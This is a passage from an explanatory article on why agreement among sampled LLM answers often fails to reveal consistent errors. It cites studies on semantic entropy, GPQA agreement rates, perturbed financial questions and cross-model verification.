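Semantic entropy was much better than token probability at detecting errors that varied between samples, but slightly worse than guessing at detecting self-consistent ones. The poor result on self-consistent errors is partly true by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which all the samples agreed. But the other scores, which don't measure agreement, also did worse on these errors than on those that varied.

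### Answers that are consistent but wrong

Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining mistakes may therefore be ones that voting can't correct and agreement among samples can't reveal.

Ding found a similar pattern in 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. The table shows how often at least 80 per cent of 50 samples agreed on the answer to a GPQA Diamond question, and how often that majority was wrong.

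| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong on those questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did, but its answers were no more accurate. Step-by-step reasoning reduced errors without changing how often the samples agreed. Ding repeated the test with three Claude models, using 48 questions and ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80 per cent agreement on 88 per cent of the questions and was wrong on 36 per cent of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20 per cent of the questions where it reached that level of agreement. A few answer keys may be wrong, which would make some of these models look less accurate than they are.

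Errors can also persist when the question is changed. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets of financial questions, three of them from professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways, including rewording it, reordering its options, translating it and adding irrelevant text. They made three versions for each type of change and scored the answers' consistency from 0 to 1.

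Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60 per cent had a consistency of at least 0.8. In 78 per cent of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Raising the threshold helped little, because most of these errors had perfect or near-perfect consistency.

Consistency is still useful for filtering, even though 60 per cent of the wrong answers passed the 0.8 threshold. About 90 per cent of all answers passed it, so many errors would be expected to pass too. Answers above the threshold were wrong 5.8 per cent of the time and those below it 33.7 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent overall. Keeping only the answers that passed therefore cut the error rate by a third. The study counts each question once for every type of change, so the wrong answers come from a much smaller number of questions.

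Sometimes more agreement goes with more errors. Ghinassi, Nguyen Gia La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, tested models on questions about sound, images and video, with six answers to each. On the audio questions, this happened with every agreement score. An agreement threshold chosen on text questions could therefore do harm on audio.

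### Checks from outside the samples

If a model repeats the same mistake across samples, detecting it requires evidence from another source. Tan and colleagues gave each answer to a second model and trained a probe on that model's internal activations. Combining this probe with one on the original model raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the best verifier was a larger model from a different family, Llama 3.1 70B. The method needs labelled training questions and access to both models' activations, which commercial services don't normally provide.

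A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Zhang and colleagues found more overlap between GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which shared 159 consistent errors, compared with about 45 expected if their mistakes were independent. Some of that excess is expected because difficult questions are difficult for both models. But Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong on a GPQA question, they chose the same wrong option in half to 71 per cent of cases, compared with 27 to 38 per cent expected from their usual choices. Agreement between models from two companies is stronger evidence than agreement within one model, but both can still be making the same mistake.

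Sending low-agreement questions to a larger, more expensive model doesn't always improve accuracy. In Ding's simulation, a system that did this reached at most 36 per cent accuracy, while using GPT-4.1 mini for every question reached 40 per cent. The larger GPT-4.1 was not more accurate on these questions.

On multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options between samples is an easy way to check whether agreement depends on their order. Ding did this for 48 GPQA questions and found that GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35 per cent of them, and GPT-4.1's on 56 per cent. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. So some of the agreement among ordinary samples came from the position of the options, and voting over shuffled versions would keep that agreement from counting as evidence for the answer.

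Solving the problem by a different method can also expose an error. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* alternates between reasoning in words and writing a program, and treats matching answers from the two as strong evidence that the answer is correct. Programs also corrected some wrong majorities in Ma and Zhang's test on competition problems.
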